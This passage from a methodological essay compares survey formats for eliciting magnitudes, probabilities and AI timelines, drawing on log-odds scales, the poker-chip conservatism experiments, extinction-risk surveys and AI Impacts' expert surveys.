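Hu (2020) compared a similar tool, Distribution Builder, with sliders that set the probability of each category. Distribution Builder was usually more accurate, but not always when the distribution should have had a long right tail. This weakness might disappear if each column covers half an order of magnitude, because the respondent's beliefs about compute then have no such tail. She would need about 20 columns to cover 10^24 to 10^34, plus one at each end for anything beyond. With 100 balls, she can't express a chance smaller than 1%, so the survey should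 ask about extreme outcomes separately.

Making people consider every possible outcome might also reduce overprecision. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided the whole range of possible answers into intervals and asked people for the probability of each. Overprecision fell significantly in all three experiments. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, argue that confounds make such results hard to interpret.

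Wider ranges also may not show better judgement here. People who spread probability evenly over the intervals will produce wide ranges even if they haven't thought about unlikely outcomes. With compute, a designer could get ranges of almost any width by adding intervals at the ends. A fair test would have to vary the number of intervals and check that the ranges still contained the true value as often as stated.

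### Using both formats

Survey designers can ask for values first and then use probabilities as a check. After the compute respondent gives her five quantiles, she estimates the chance that training will take more than 10^32 FLOP. If she says 15%, that conflicts with her 95% point of 10^32, which implies 5%, so she sees both answers and chooses the one she prefers. Because she gives her values first, the threshold can't influence them. This order also lets designers choose thresholds that suit each respondent, though everyone should get at least one of the same thresholds so that their answers are comparable.

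Some forecasting tools already combine values and probabilities. In *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (2025), forecasters shaped a probability curve for the date of an event while the screen showed its median and quartiles as lines and numbers. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a forecasting benchmark set in a simulated world, pairs questions about probabilities with questions about values. One question might ask whether a civilization's treasury will exceed a threshold on a future turn, while the other asks for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the forecast for the treasury's size.

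Researchers could also use paired questions to compare the formats for very uncertain quantities. They could ask AI experts about the training computation of models due within a year, with half the experts giving values first and half giving probabilities first. Each expert's first answers would not be influenced by the other format, and researchers would learn the true figures soon enough to check which first answers were closer.

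## How do formats for magnitudes differ from formats for probabilities?

Estimates of a probability can spread as widely as estimates of compute or deaths. In one survey of college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When people from the same sample answered in another format, the median was 1 in 15 million. A logarithmic scale can fit both answers. But a probability has an upper limit as well as a lower one, so a scale designed for FLOP needs some changes before it suits a probability. Findings about one kind of question also don't always apply to the other.

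### Log-odds

Any estimate of the computation a training run will need can be doubled, but doubling a probability of 60% would give 120%, which is impossible. This problem doesn't arise with odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, and doubling those gives 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds:

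log-odds = log10(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability. Log-odds are 0 when p is 50%, fall without limit as p approaches 0, and rise without limit as p approaches 1. (Statisticians usually use natural logarithms, but with base 10 a change of 1 means a factor of ten in the odds.)

The table below shows where five probabilities fall on three sliders, each 1,000 pixels wide. The percent slider runs from 0 to 100%, the log slider from 1 in 100 million to 100%, and the log-odds slider from −8 to +8.

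| Probability | Logarithm | Log-odds | Pixel on percent slider | Pixel on log slider | Pixel on log-odds slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | −0.0004 | +3.00 | 999 | 1,000 | 687 |
| 50% | −0.30 | 0 | 500 | 962 | 500 |
| 5% | −1.30 | −1.28 | 50 | 837 | 420 |
| 0.1% | −3.00 | −3.00 | 1 | 625 | 313 |
| 1 in 10 million | −7.00 | −7.00 | 0.0001 | 125 | 63 |

Nobody could enter 1 in 10 million on the percent slider. The log slider makes such small probabilities easy to enter but fits the whole range from 50% to 99.9% into its last 38 pixels. On the log-odds slider, 0.1% and 99.9% are equally far from the middle.

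For small probabilities, the logarithm and the log-odds are almost the same, because 1 − p is close to 1. Even at 5% they differ by 0.02 in base 10. A plain log scale is therefore good enough for a risk that everyone considers small, such as an asteroid impact this year, but a poor choice when some respondents think an event is very unlikely and others think it is almost certain.

Log-odds also treat an event and its opposite alike. A forecaster who lowers her estimate of the probability of extinction from 5% to 0.5% also raises her estimate for survival from 95% to 99.5%. On a base-10 log scale, the size of the change is 1 for extinction and about 0.02 for survival. In base-10 log-odds, it is about 1.02 for both. Magnitudes don't have this problem, because a number of FLOP has no opposite.

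### Odds scales and poker chips

Log-odds also suit probabilities because they make it easier to apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on evidence. The theorem multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In log-odds, this multiplication becomes addition, so each piece of evidence adds or subtracts an amount.

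*Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) describes a small experiment based on this rule. Fifteen students saw poker chips drawn one at a time and judged whether they came from a bag that was 70% red and 30% blue or one with the proportions reversed. Each red chip should multiply the odds in favour of the mostly red bag by 70/30, or about 2.3. Five students answered by dividing 100 washers between two pegs, which is a probability format. Another five stated odds aloud, and the last five set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds.

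All three groups were too cautious. Once six more red chips than blue have appeared, the correct probability that the bag is the mostly red one is 99.4%. The lines that Edwards and his co-author Mary Ann Price Swain fitted to the answers imply about 85% for the group with the logarithmic scale, 83% for the group that spoke their odds, and between 68% and 83% for those with washers, depending on the student. The advantage of odds was larger early on. By the third chip, estimates on the logarithmic scale were 60% more accurate than those made with washers, and by the twentieth they were 24% more accurate.

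Swain and Edwards explain that students who raise a probability have less and less room left below 100%, while odds can always go higher. They conclude that this limit contributes to people's caution but isn't the main cause. With five students in each group, the small difference between the two odds formats means little. The odds formats also caused a new mistake. In a second session with 60–40 bags, seven of the ten students who gave odds reported the ratio of red to blue chips they had seen, so the researchers didn't analyse that session.

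Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, also found that estimates came closest to Bayes' theorem when people gave odds on a logarithmic scale. The two reports come from the same laboratory and may not be independent. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, attributed people's caution to how they respond. If that is right, a better scale could remove much of the error, but if people instead underrate the evidence, a new scale can't correct their beliefs.

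More extreme answers helped with the poker chips because people had been too cautious, but they don't always help. In *Odds Versus Probabilities for Categorical Events*, fifty people judged which of several possible events was correct. Their answers were too extreme in both formats, and slightly more so when given as odds. Most of the difference came from the coarse start of the odds scale, which jumped from 1:1 to 2:1 (50% to 67%).

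These experiments are a weak guide to questions about rare disasters. The experimenters knew exactly how strong the students' poker-chip evidence was, and the correct answers were mostly probabilities above 50%. A forecaster thinking about extinction has no agreed likelihood ratios to multiply, and nobody knows whether her answer is too cautious or too extreme.

### Five per cent or 1 in 15 million

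The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

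The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5%, compared with 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2% for the graduates, 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters.

In a follow-up, the institute asked members of the same public sample to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". Before answering, they saw the probabilities of ten events, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median chance of extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million. The earlier medians were 750,000 and 600,000 times higher, respectively, a difference of nearly six orders of magnitude in each case.

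The ratio between the two risks hardly changed: the median for AI extinction was 40% of the median for all extinction in the first survey and 50% in the second. These are ratios of medians, so they don't describe any one person, but they resemble what Brown and Siegler found with national populations, where people's sense of scale changed a great deal but their ranking of the countries hardly changed. The graduates may have had a fairly steady view of AI's share of the risk while having almost no idea how large the total risk was.

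The 1-in-X format effectively turns a probability question into a magnitude question, because X has no upper limit. Respondents who have no idea how large X should be will look for guidance, and the ten events provided some. The format also works badly for high probabilities, because the highest whole-number answer below certainty is 1 in 2. Someone who believes extinction is 70% likely can't give that answer.

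### Was it the format or the examples?

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which change lowered the answers. Percentages may make people's answers too high. People mostly see percentages between 1% and 99%, and someone who thinks of extinction as "possible but extremely unlikely" may type 1 or 2 because those look like very small numbers. A commentator on the survey suggested that 0.1% feels low while 1 in 1,000 feels high, although they are equal.

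Alternatively, the examples may have made the second set of answers too low. Being killed by lightning and becoming president are vivid examples of things that almost never happen, and people may have grouped extinction with them. These examples are almost no help in estimating the probability of extinction, because they concern what happens to one person among millions, for which there are records, rather than a single event that would affect everyone.

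Confusion could also explain some of the fall, since a larger X means a smaller chance. A very worried respondent might have typed a very large number. Compression can't explain the fall, because people who underestimate large numbers will make X too small and the probability too high.

The best evidence that format alone can change estimates comes from *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021). People in the UK read descriptions of five fictional people and estimated each one's chance of dying if infected. One group typed a percentage, another typed how many out of 100 such people would die, and a third how many out of 1,000. For all five descriptions, estimates were highest in the percentage group and lowest in the group answering out of 1,000. A percentage and a number out of 100 mean the same thing, so only the format can explain the difference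 between those two groups.

In a separate experiment, Freeman and colleagues gave people the probability and asked how high the risk felt, on a slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk". People rated risks written as "1 in x" highest and percentages lowest. For risks between 1% and 20%, the gap was about 30 points out of 100. This fits the first reading of the extinction survey. If 1 in 100 feels riskier than 1%, someone who wants to express a very low risk has to choose a smaller probability in the 1-in-X format.

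But Freeman and colleagues also found that context can affect people's ratings more than the number does. Some participants read that an 85-year-old man with two health conditions had a 0.1% risk of dying, and that a healthy 30-year-old had a 20% risk. They rated the older man's risk as higher. The gap between percentages and frequencies also shrank when people had other information. So the ten examples could have had a large effect too. None of the COVID-19 experiments asked anyone to fill in an X, and the risks that people rated went no lower than 0.01%. We therefore can't tell from them how much of the six orders of magnitude came from the format and how much from the examples.

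A simple experiment could separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of the examples. Researchers would randomly assign people to answer in percentages or in the 1-in-X format, and to see examples of either rare events or common ones, such as a die landing on five. Suppose the median answer in percentages is 5% with common events and 0.0005% with rare ones. The examples would account for four orders of magnitude. If switching to 1-in-X with common events lowered the median by two orders, the format would account for another two, assuming that the two effects simply add up. Adding a group that sees no examples would show whether the common events had raised the answers.

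### Would experts be affected?

An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought that the format probably affected the tournament's participants less than it affected the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to reasoning about probabilities. Both reasons are plausible. For example, someone who has argued for years that the risk is 10% is unlikely to answer 1 in 10 million because of a list of examples.

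Nobody has tested this, however, and the effect on both groups could be large even if it were smaller than the effect on the public, which was nearly six orders of magnitude. If a new format lowered the experts' 3% estimate for AI extinction by four orders of magnitude, the estimate would become 3 in a million. If it lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% by three orders, the estimate would become about 1 in 260,000. A reader would draw very different conclusions about the risk from these numbers than from the original ones.

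Freeman and colleagues' COVID-19 research gives a small reason to doubt that skill with numbers is enough to protect people from the effects of format. When people saw probabilities with no other information, the more numerate generally rated the risks as lower, but the format affected their ratings about as much as it affected those of less numerate people. The participants were members of the public rating someone else's numbers, so superforecasters producing their own could easily be different.

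*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) describes plans to study very small probabilities. The institute would check whether top forecasters contradict themselves when they judge such probabilities, and test their accuracy in simulated worlds where researchers know the right answer. It was also trying out comparisons, in which people say whether a risk is higher or lower than that of an event such as a lightning strike. One reader proposed asking first for the order of magnitude (for example, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000) and then narrowing it down.

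A year later, in Rodriguez and Harris's podcast episode *#200* (2024), the institute's research director Ezra Karger said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". In late 2025, one of the institute's researchers wrote that its newer panel of AI experts would include tests of framing. The institute doesn't seem to have published results from any of this work, so there is still no good estimate of how much the format changes experts' answers.

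For now, a survey that compares risks with familiar events should space those events evenly in log-odds and include some that are more likely than not. Reference values for compute should likewise cover the whole plausible range.

### Showing a probability on a logarithmic scale

Freeman and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison of linear and logarithmic scales for a risk. They randomly assigned 1,820 people to see a 12% or a 0.1% chance of dying from COVID-19 on one of the two scales. They expected the 12% risk to look worse on the logarithmic scale, because it appears higher up. On a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 100%, for example, 12% is 77% of the way up.

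The researchers found no significant difference between the linear and logarithmic scales. On average, people rated the 12% risk at 39 out of 100 with the linear scale and 40 with the logarithmic one. Worry and self-reported understanding were also similar. Trust was slightly lower with the logarithmic scale (4.0 against 4.2 out of 7). The researchers call this difference significant in their discussion, but it wasn't after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.06).

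The researchers didn't analyse the 0.1% risk, which is the more relevant case for rare disasters, because some participants had seen a faulty graphic. People also saw the 12% risk written as a number beside the scale, so they could ignore the scale's spacing, which a respondent who has to choose a position on it can't do. The experiment is therefore reassuring about using a logarithmic chart to report a forecast, as long as the number is printed on it, but it provides little evidence about using one to collect forecasts.

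### Magnified scales, words and "50"

A magnified scale is an ordinary percentage line with its lowest section enlarged, a compromise between linear and logarithmic spacing. If half of a 1,000-pixel slider covers 0 to 1% and the other half covers the rest, a 0.1% risk is 50 pixels from the end instead of one. Unlike a log or log-odds scale, it also includes zero. But each pixel in the enlarged half represents 1 in 50,000, so 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million still fall on the same pixel. The format would suit a question about a serious accident next year better than one about extinction.

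People can also express probabilities in words. *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* asked people how large or small the chance was that their house would flood, offering seven answers, and then asked for a more precise estimate. It cites earlier work on flu vaccination in which a question in words may have predicted behaviour better than a percentage. But people mean different things by the same phrase, so nobody can compare the answers with the true risk.

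Asking for both a verbal rating and a number would have made the extinction survey easier to interpret. If people chose "extremely unlikely" both times but gave 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in the other, their opinion was probably stable and the format determined the number. If they moved from "unlikely" to "almost impossible", the examples may have changed what they believed.

Some people also write "50%" when they mean "I don't know", instead of meaning that the event is as likely as not. A few such answers can dominate an average. Suppose 90 members of a panel believe that a disaster has a 1-in-a-million chance, and ten have no idea and write 50%. The mean is 5%, although not one of the hundred believes that figure. The median is still 1 in a million. (Averaging odds instead of probabilities would give yet another answer.)

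Magnitude questions have no equivalent of 50%, which everyone recognises as a possible way of saying "I don't know". A respondent who has no idea how many FLOP an AI surgeon needs might leave the slider in the middle or copy a figure from an earlier question, and an analyst would find that harder to spot than a cluster of answers at 50%. A "don't know" button is useful for both kinds of question. For probabilities, the survey can also ask anyone who answers 50% whether she meant even odds or didn't know.

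### What the lowest category hides

Surveys of the public often ask people to choose from a list of categories instead of giving a number, and for rare events the lowest categories matter most. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a March 2026 Harvard talk about a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose from seven categories, ranging from "Under 5%" to "Above 95%". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer rose from the 40–60% category to the 60–80% category.

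The answer "Under 5%" covers probabilities that differ by many orders of magnitude. Someone who thinks the chance is 4% and someone who thinks it is 1 in 15 million would both have to choose it. Kestin and Soares counted that answer as 2.5%, which is 375,000 times the second person's estimate. If the talk had raised someone's estimate from 1 in a million to 1%, the survey would have recorded no change.

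Kestin and Soares note that moving up one category could mean a change of 5 percentage points near the ends of the scale or 20 in the middle. In log-odds, the categories at the ends are wider than those in the middle. The category from 40% to 60% spans only 0.35 in base-10 log-odds, while "Under 5%" has no lower limit.

This probably made little difference to the main result, because 57% of the matched audience had put the risk at 40% or higher before the talk. It would matter more with other respondents, such as the AI researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues, from which Kestin and Soares adapted their question. Those researchers typed their own numbers and gave a median of 5%, so at least half of them would have been in the lowest category or at its edge.

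Precision at the low end also matters less for estimating a mean than for making a decision about a rare event. If a tenth of respondents choose "Under 5%" and we count each answer as 2.5%, using their true beliefs instead could change the mean by at most 0.25 percentage points. But if everyone considers an event unlikely, the whole panel might choose that category, and we would learn only that the mean is between 0 and 5%.

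Adding categories such as "1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000" would capture the missing orders of magnitude, but it could lower the answers through partition dependence. As with ranges for compute, designers should randomly assign respondents to different lists of categories and report how much the answers differ.

The Harvard survey also shows how to look for people who answer 50% to mean "I don't know". Its middle category was labelled "roughly a coin flip", and respondents separately rated their confidence, with "pure guess" as the lowest answer. Researchers could check whether people who chose the coin flip were especially likely to say they were guessing.

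### What carries over between the two

The influence of ranges and reference values carries over best between magnitudes and probabilities. The ten events in the extinction survey and the light bulbs in the energy studies both gave people a sense of scale they lacked, though not necessarily the right one. In both cases, comparisons between items were more robust than absolute numbers. Asking experts how many times more likely one AI disaster is than another may therefore be more informative than asking for the probability of each, though someone still has to estimate at least one absolute probability.

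The advice about logarithmic spacing applies only partly to probabilities. Small probabilities need it as much as large magnitudes do, but a scale for a contested risk should use log-odds so that it has room near both 0 and 1. The poker-chip experiments show that using odds can make people less cautious when they have clear evidence, but they are not evidence that a logarithmic slider improves estimates of FLOP or deaths.

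Magnitudes and probabilities also differ in how far off an estimate can be. An estimate of FLOP can be too high or too low by any factor. A stated probability of 5% can be at most 20 times too low, because no probability exceeds 100%, but it can be a million times too high. If percentages do inflate people's answers about rare events, they can therefore inflate them by any factor.

Showing respondents their answer in several forms is an easy precaution. Freeman and colleagues recommend giving the public a risk as both a percentage and a number out of 10,000, because the two leave different impressions. Similarly, after a respondent types 2%, a survey could display "2%, or 1 in 50, or 200 in 10,000" and let them change the answer. No experiment seems to have tested whether this narrows the gap between formats.

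Magnitude questions can't avoid these problems entirely, because describing the far tail of a magnitude requires a small probability. The respondent who gave 10^26 and 10^32 FLOP as her 5% and 95% points for the AI surgeon has a curve that puts the chance of training taking more than 10^35 FLOP at about 1 in 2,000. If a survey asks her for that chance as a percentage and she types 1 because it looks small enough, her answer is 20 times too high.

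## How should questions about AI timelines be asked?

A timeline survey should first ask for the chance that the milestone will ever be reached, then ask for dates, and then check the dates against a probability. But the definition of the milestone seems to matter more than the format of the question. In the largest surveys of AI researchers, the typical predicted wait roughly doubled when researchers gave probabilities instead of years, and roughly quadrupled when they were asked about automating every occupation instead of every task. Unlike most of the evidence so far, these results come from AI researchers answering questions about AI. But because nobody knows the true dates, the surveys show only how much the answers differ, not which are more accurate.

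### Dates and durations

The time until an event can't be negative and has no upper limit. Unlike a number of FLOP, it can be infinite, because the event may never happen. A respondent can state it as a date or a duration.

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 sees a 10% chance of an AI surgeon within 3 years, 50% within 12 years and 90% within 60. Her range is nearly symmetric in ratios, since her median is four times her 10% point and her 90% point is five times her median. In years it is lopsided, with 9 years below the median and 48 above it. A range symmetric in years, centred on 12 and reaching 60, would have to start in 1990, 36 years before her forecast.

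Logarithmic spacing therefore suits her beliefs, but a logarithmic scale in "years from now" has a zero that moves. On a slider from 1 to 100 years, her three answers are 24%, 54% and 89% of the way along. If she takes the survey again in 2028 and still believes in the same dates, her answers become 1, 10 and 58 years, which are 0%, 50% and 88% of the way along. She has to move the first handle by a quarter of the scale to express an unchanged opinion. If she leaves all three where they were, she postpones every date by two years. (Strictly, she should revise her dates a little. If nobody has built the system by 2028, she can rule out the first two years, which held about 5% of her probability, and her median moves to about 2039.)

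The choice between date and duration also affects what readers conclude from repeated surveys. AI Impacts, the research group behind the surveys by Grace and colleagues, has asked since 2016 when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for a 50% chance moved only from 2061 to 2060, but the wait fell from 45 years to 36.6, the figure in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Readers could conclude from the dates that researchers hadn't changed their minds, or from the waits that they expected the milestone sooner.

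It also matters whether the same people answer each time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which newly contacted researchers gave a 50% date of 2060, close to the 2016 result. But researchers who had also taken part in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, so the wait they forecast grew from 46 years to 57.

Durations can also mislead when a survey is published long after it was run, because readers may count from the publication date. AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the 50% date for all tasks was 2042, 18 years after the survey. A reader who counted 18 years from publication would get 2044.

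Calendar dates are better for a survey that researchers plan to repeat, with the duration shown beside each one ("2038, 12 years from now"). The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters the same question about AI's impact in 2040 twice, about nine months apart. Because the date stayed the same, nobody had to adjust for the time that had passed.

### The same milestone in two formats

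AI Impacts randomly assigns participants to the quantile or the probability format and keeps each person in that format throughout the survey. In the probability format, the last date is 40 years away for all tasks and 50 years away for all occupations.

In 2023, the pooled answers about all tasks gave a 50% chance after 17 years in the quantile format and 34 years in the probability format. Grace and colleagues found that the probability format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. According to its methods *FAQ*, AI Impacts keeps both formats because earlier surveys had shown that answers were sensitive to the wording.

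Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulated the 2023 answers before any curve fitting. These are the medians:

| Milestone | Years until a 10% chance | Years until a 50% chance | Years until a 90% chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance at the last date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 5 | 20 | 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
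| All occupations | 40 | 70 | 100 | 0% | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

The median researcher who gave years put a 50% chance of AI performing all tasks 20 years away, while the median researcher who gave probabilities put it 40 years away. The gap was also large for narrower milestones. Among researchers who gave probabilities, the median answer was a 50% chance that AI could replace retail salespeople by 2043. Among those who gave years, about 85% gave 2043 or an earlier year for the same 50% chance.

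Partition dependence doesn't explain this pattern well. It should pull answers about a single date towards 50%, which would raise low probabilities for early dates. But the median chance given for all tasks within 10 years was only 10%, while the other group's years imply more than 25%.

A more promising explanation is that people anchor on their own first answer. In the quantile format, they may start with a few years for the 10% chance and add too little for the 50% and 90% chances, which makes their dates too early. In the probability format, they may start with a low chance for 10 years and raise it too little for the later dates, which makes the milestone seem too distant. Reversing the order of the three questions for a random half of each group would test this.

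There is no good reason yet to prefer either format's dates, but the survey's 39 narrower tasks, such as coding a payment site from scratch, may eventually provide one. Researchers gave forecasts for these tasks in both formats and expected AI to manage most of them within ten years, so the two sets of forecasts can be compared with what happens.

### All tasks or all occupations

The larger gap in the table is between its two rows. AI Impacts calls the first milestone "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" requires the same of every occupation. An occupation seems to consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the 50% dates in 2023 were 2047 and 2116, or waits of 24 and 93 years. Portfolio reports that the dates in the fourth survey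 were 2042 and 2098, or waits of 18 and 74 years. Both dates became earlier, but the second wait was still about four times the first.

We can't attribute the whole gap to the definitions, because the questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the question about occupations had first estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and estimated a date for it. Thinking about such a late
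 date first probably leads people to give a late date for all occupations. Asking some people about full automation without these earlier questions would show how much they affect the answers.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may imagine people keeping a few jobs, such as priest, or may not be thinking carefully. The first suggestion is plausible because respondents may skim the instructions, which tell them to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage.

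A third kind of question gave an answer close to the one about tasks. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extrapolating from their answers gave a median of 19 more years. The 93-year estimate could still be right, because the last few occupations could take much longer than a typical research area.

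AI Impacts varied both the question format and the milestone, which shows that each affects the answers separately. All occupations came later than all tasks in both formats, and the probability format gave later dates for both milestones. Most comparisons between surveys lack this design, and surveys can define the same term differently. Müller and Bostrom also asked about "high-level machine intelligence" in 2012 and 2013, but their questionnaire, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), defines it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is a much easier standard than doing every task better and more cheaply.

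### People who think it will never happen

Researchers who use the quantile format ask respondents for the dates by which a milestone has a 50% and a 90% chance of being reached. A person who thinks there is a 20% chance that the milestone will never be reached has no 90% date, because her probability never rises above 80%. If she puts the chance of "never" above 50%, she has no median date either.

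In Adamczewski's figures for all occupations, the median wait for a 90% chance is 100 years and the mean is about a million years. Since AI Impacts counted each "never" as 100 million years, one "never" in every hundred answers would be enough to produce that mean. The probability format avoids absurd numbers but doesn't show which respondents think the milestone will never happen. A researcher who gives a 10% chance within 50 years might expect the milestone in the following century or might doubt that it is possible.

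Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked about "never" directly. In May 2024, they surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning it could perceive or feel things from its own point of view. Some respondents gave the chance that this would happen by 2024, 2034 and 2100. Others gave the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and could not answer "never". The survey asked separately for the chance that it would never happen, and the median answer was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public.

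So at least half of the public sample held a belief that rules out a 90% date. Those who got the quantile format still had to give one, and their median answer was 2075. Those who gave probabilities instead put the chance at only 60% by 2100. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the missing option may have made the dates in the quantile format too early.

The two formats agreed better near the middle of the distribution. After the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, the median forecasts did not differ significantly between formats (p = 0.88). The twofold gap in AI Impacts' surveys therefore may not appear in every timeline question. One possible reason is that Dreksler and colleagues used calendar dates in both formats, while AI Impacts used numbers of years. But the surveys also asked about very different events, so the dates alone may not explain the difference.

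### Fitting a curve to three answers

To combine the two formats, researchers need a full curve for each person, because one group gives years and the other gives probabilities. They also need curves to compare successive surveys, because "within 10 years" meant by 2033 in the 2023 survey and by 2034 in the next one.

Grace and colleagues chose a gamma distribution, which is right-skewed and has two parameters, so it can match any two of a person's answers but usually not all three. For the forecaster with 3, 12 and 60 years, a gamma distribution that matches the first two answers reaches 90% after about 32 years. It leaves less than a 1% chance of a wait longer than 60 years, where she gave 10%. A lognormal distribution would fit her answers better, because one that matches her 3 and 60 years has a median of 13.4 years, close to the 12 she gave.

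Adamczewski found real cases like this. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fitting method minimised squared errors in probability, which treats a change from 90% to nearly 100% as no worse than a change from 50% to 60%. When a gamma curve fitted badly, it tended to match two answers and miss the third.

Surprisingly, the pooled curve barely changed when Adamczewski tried several other families of curves, including flexible ones that passed through all three answers. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and in the worst ones the answer the curve missed was always the 10% or the 90% point. That probably helped to limit the effect on the 50% date, which most people quote.

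The fitted curves matter more when a date lies beyond the range that the answers cover. In the question about all occupations, at least half of those who gave probabilities put the chance within 50 years at 10% or less, so their 50% dates come entirely from the shape of the curve. In the pooled forecast for all occupations, the chance doesn't reach 80% until 2843, which is weak evidence of what anyone believes. Asking about later dates, such as 100 and 200 years ahead, would replace some of this extrapolation with answers.

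Adamczewski's headline date for a 50% chance is 2073, while the published date for all tasks is 2047. The difference comes from merging the questions about tasks and occupations and taking medians across respondents instead of means, not from the curves. He merged the questions because, of seven articles he found that quoted either of the original dates, six gave only the earlier one. But no respondent was asked the merged question, and the merged date hides the largest disagreement in the data. It would be better to report both original dates together.

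### Medians with a condition attached

On Metaculus, forecasters answer date questions by shaping a probability curve over calendar dates. They can usually leave some probability beyond the last date on the axis, which covers both the event happening later and it never happening.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) splits the question in two. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It then asked for the year, assuming that this happens. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, for the year, a 25th percentile of 2039, a median of 2050 and a 75th percentile of 2065.

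It would be a mistake to read 2050 as the year by which experts see an even chance of AGI, because that date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100. The overall chance by any year before 2100 is:

overall chance by a year = chance before 2100 × chance by that year if it happens before 2100

The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, by 2065. The overall median is the year at which the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' 50% and 75% points, or about 2057. If the chance before 2100 had been 50% or less, there would be no overall median before 2100.

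This calculation assumes a shape for the curve between 2050 and 2065. That is the least worrying assumption, since any reasonable shape gives a year within that range. The calculation also assumes that respondents applied the condition. If some of them instead gave the year by which they saw an even chance overall, their answers already allow for failure, and the calculation makes them too late.

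The third assumption is that the medians of the two questions describe the same typical person. Suppose three experts give chances of 100%, 80% and 60%, with conditional medians of 2050, 2040 and 2060. The medians are 80% and 2050, as in the institute's survey, so the same calculation gives about 2057. But the first expert's overall median is 2050, the second's is about 2047 if her curve has the same shape as the panel's, and the third's is later than 2060. The median of these three dates is 2050. Analysts should therefore work out each person's overall median before pooling.

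Even 2057 isn't directly comparable with the 2042 from AI Impacts' fourth survey. The institute's question covers only jobs that are mainly non-physical, which should make the milestone easier and the date earlier. But it also requires a majority of the panel to agree, which could take time after the system exists. The respondents, survey year and format also differed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys, and here they can't be separated from the effects of these other differences.

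### An order for the questions

Before choosing a format, designers should define what counts as reaching the milestone. With the AI surgeon, for example, they would need to specify whether it must match the median surgeon or the best one, and whether it must do so in a trial or in ordinary hospitals.

The first question should then be whether the milestone will ever be reached. "Before 2100" is a good substitute for "ever" if the survey's users don't care about later dates, and it lets someone eventually check the answer. Suppose the forecaster says there is an 85% chance that an AI surgeon will ever exist.

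Next, she should give the dates by which she sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, assuming that it happens. This condition ensures that all three dates exist. Without it, a 15% chance of "never" would leave her with no 90% date. If she answers 2029, 2038 and 2086, her overall chances of it happening by those dates are 8.5%, 42.5% and 76.5%. Her overall median is about 2042, four years later than her conditional median.

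The last step, as for compute, is to check her answers in the probability format. Before showing her any of these calculations, the survey asks for the overall chance by a fixed date, say 2046. Her dates imply about 56%. AI Impacts' results suggest that many people will give a lower figure, and she might say 35%. Before she revises either answer, the survey should remind her that the dates assumed an AI surgeon would eventually exist.

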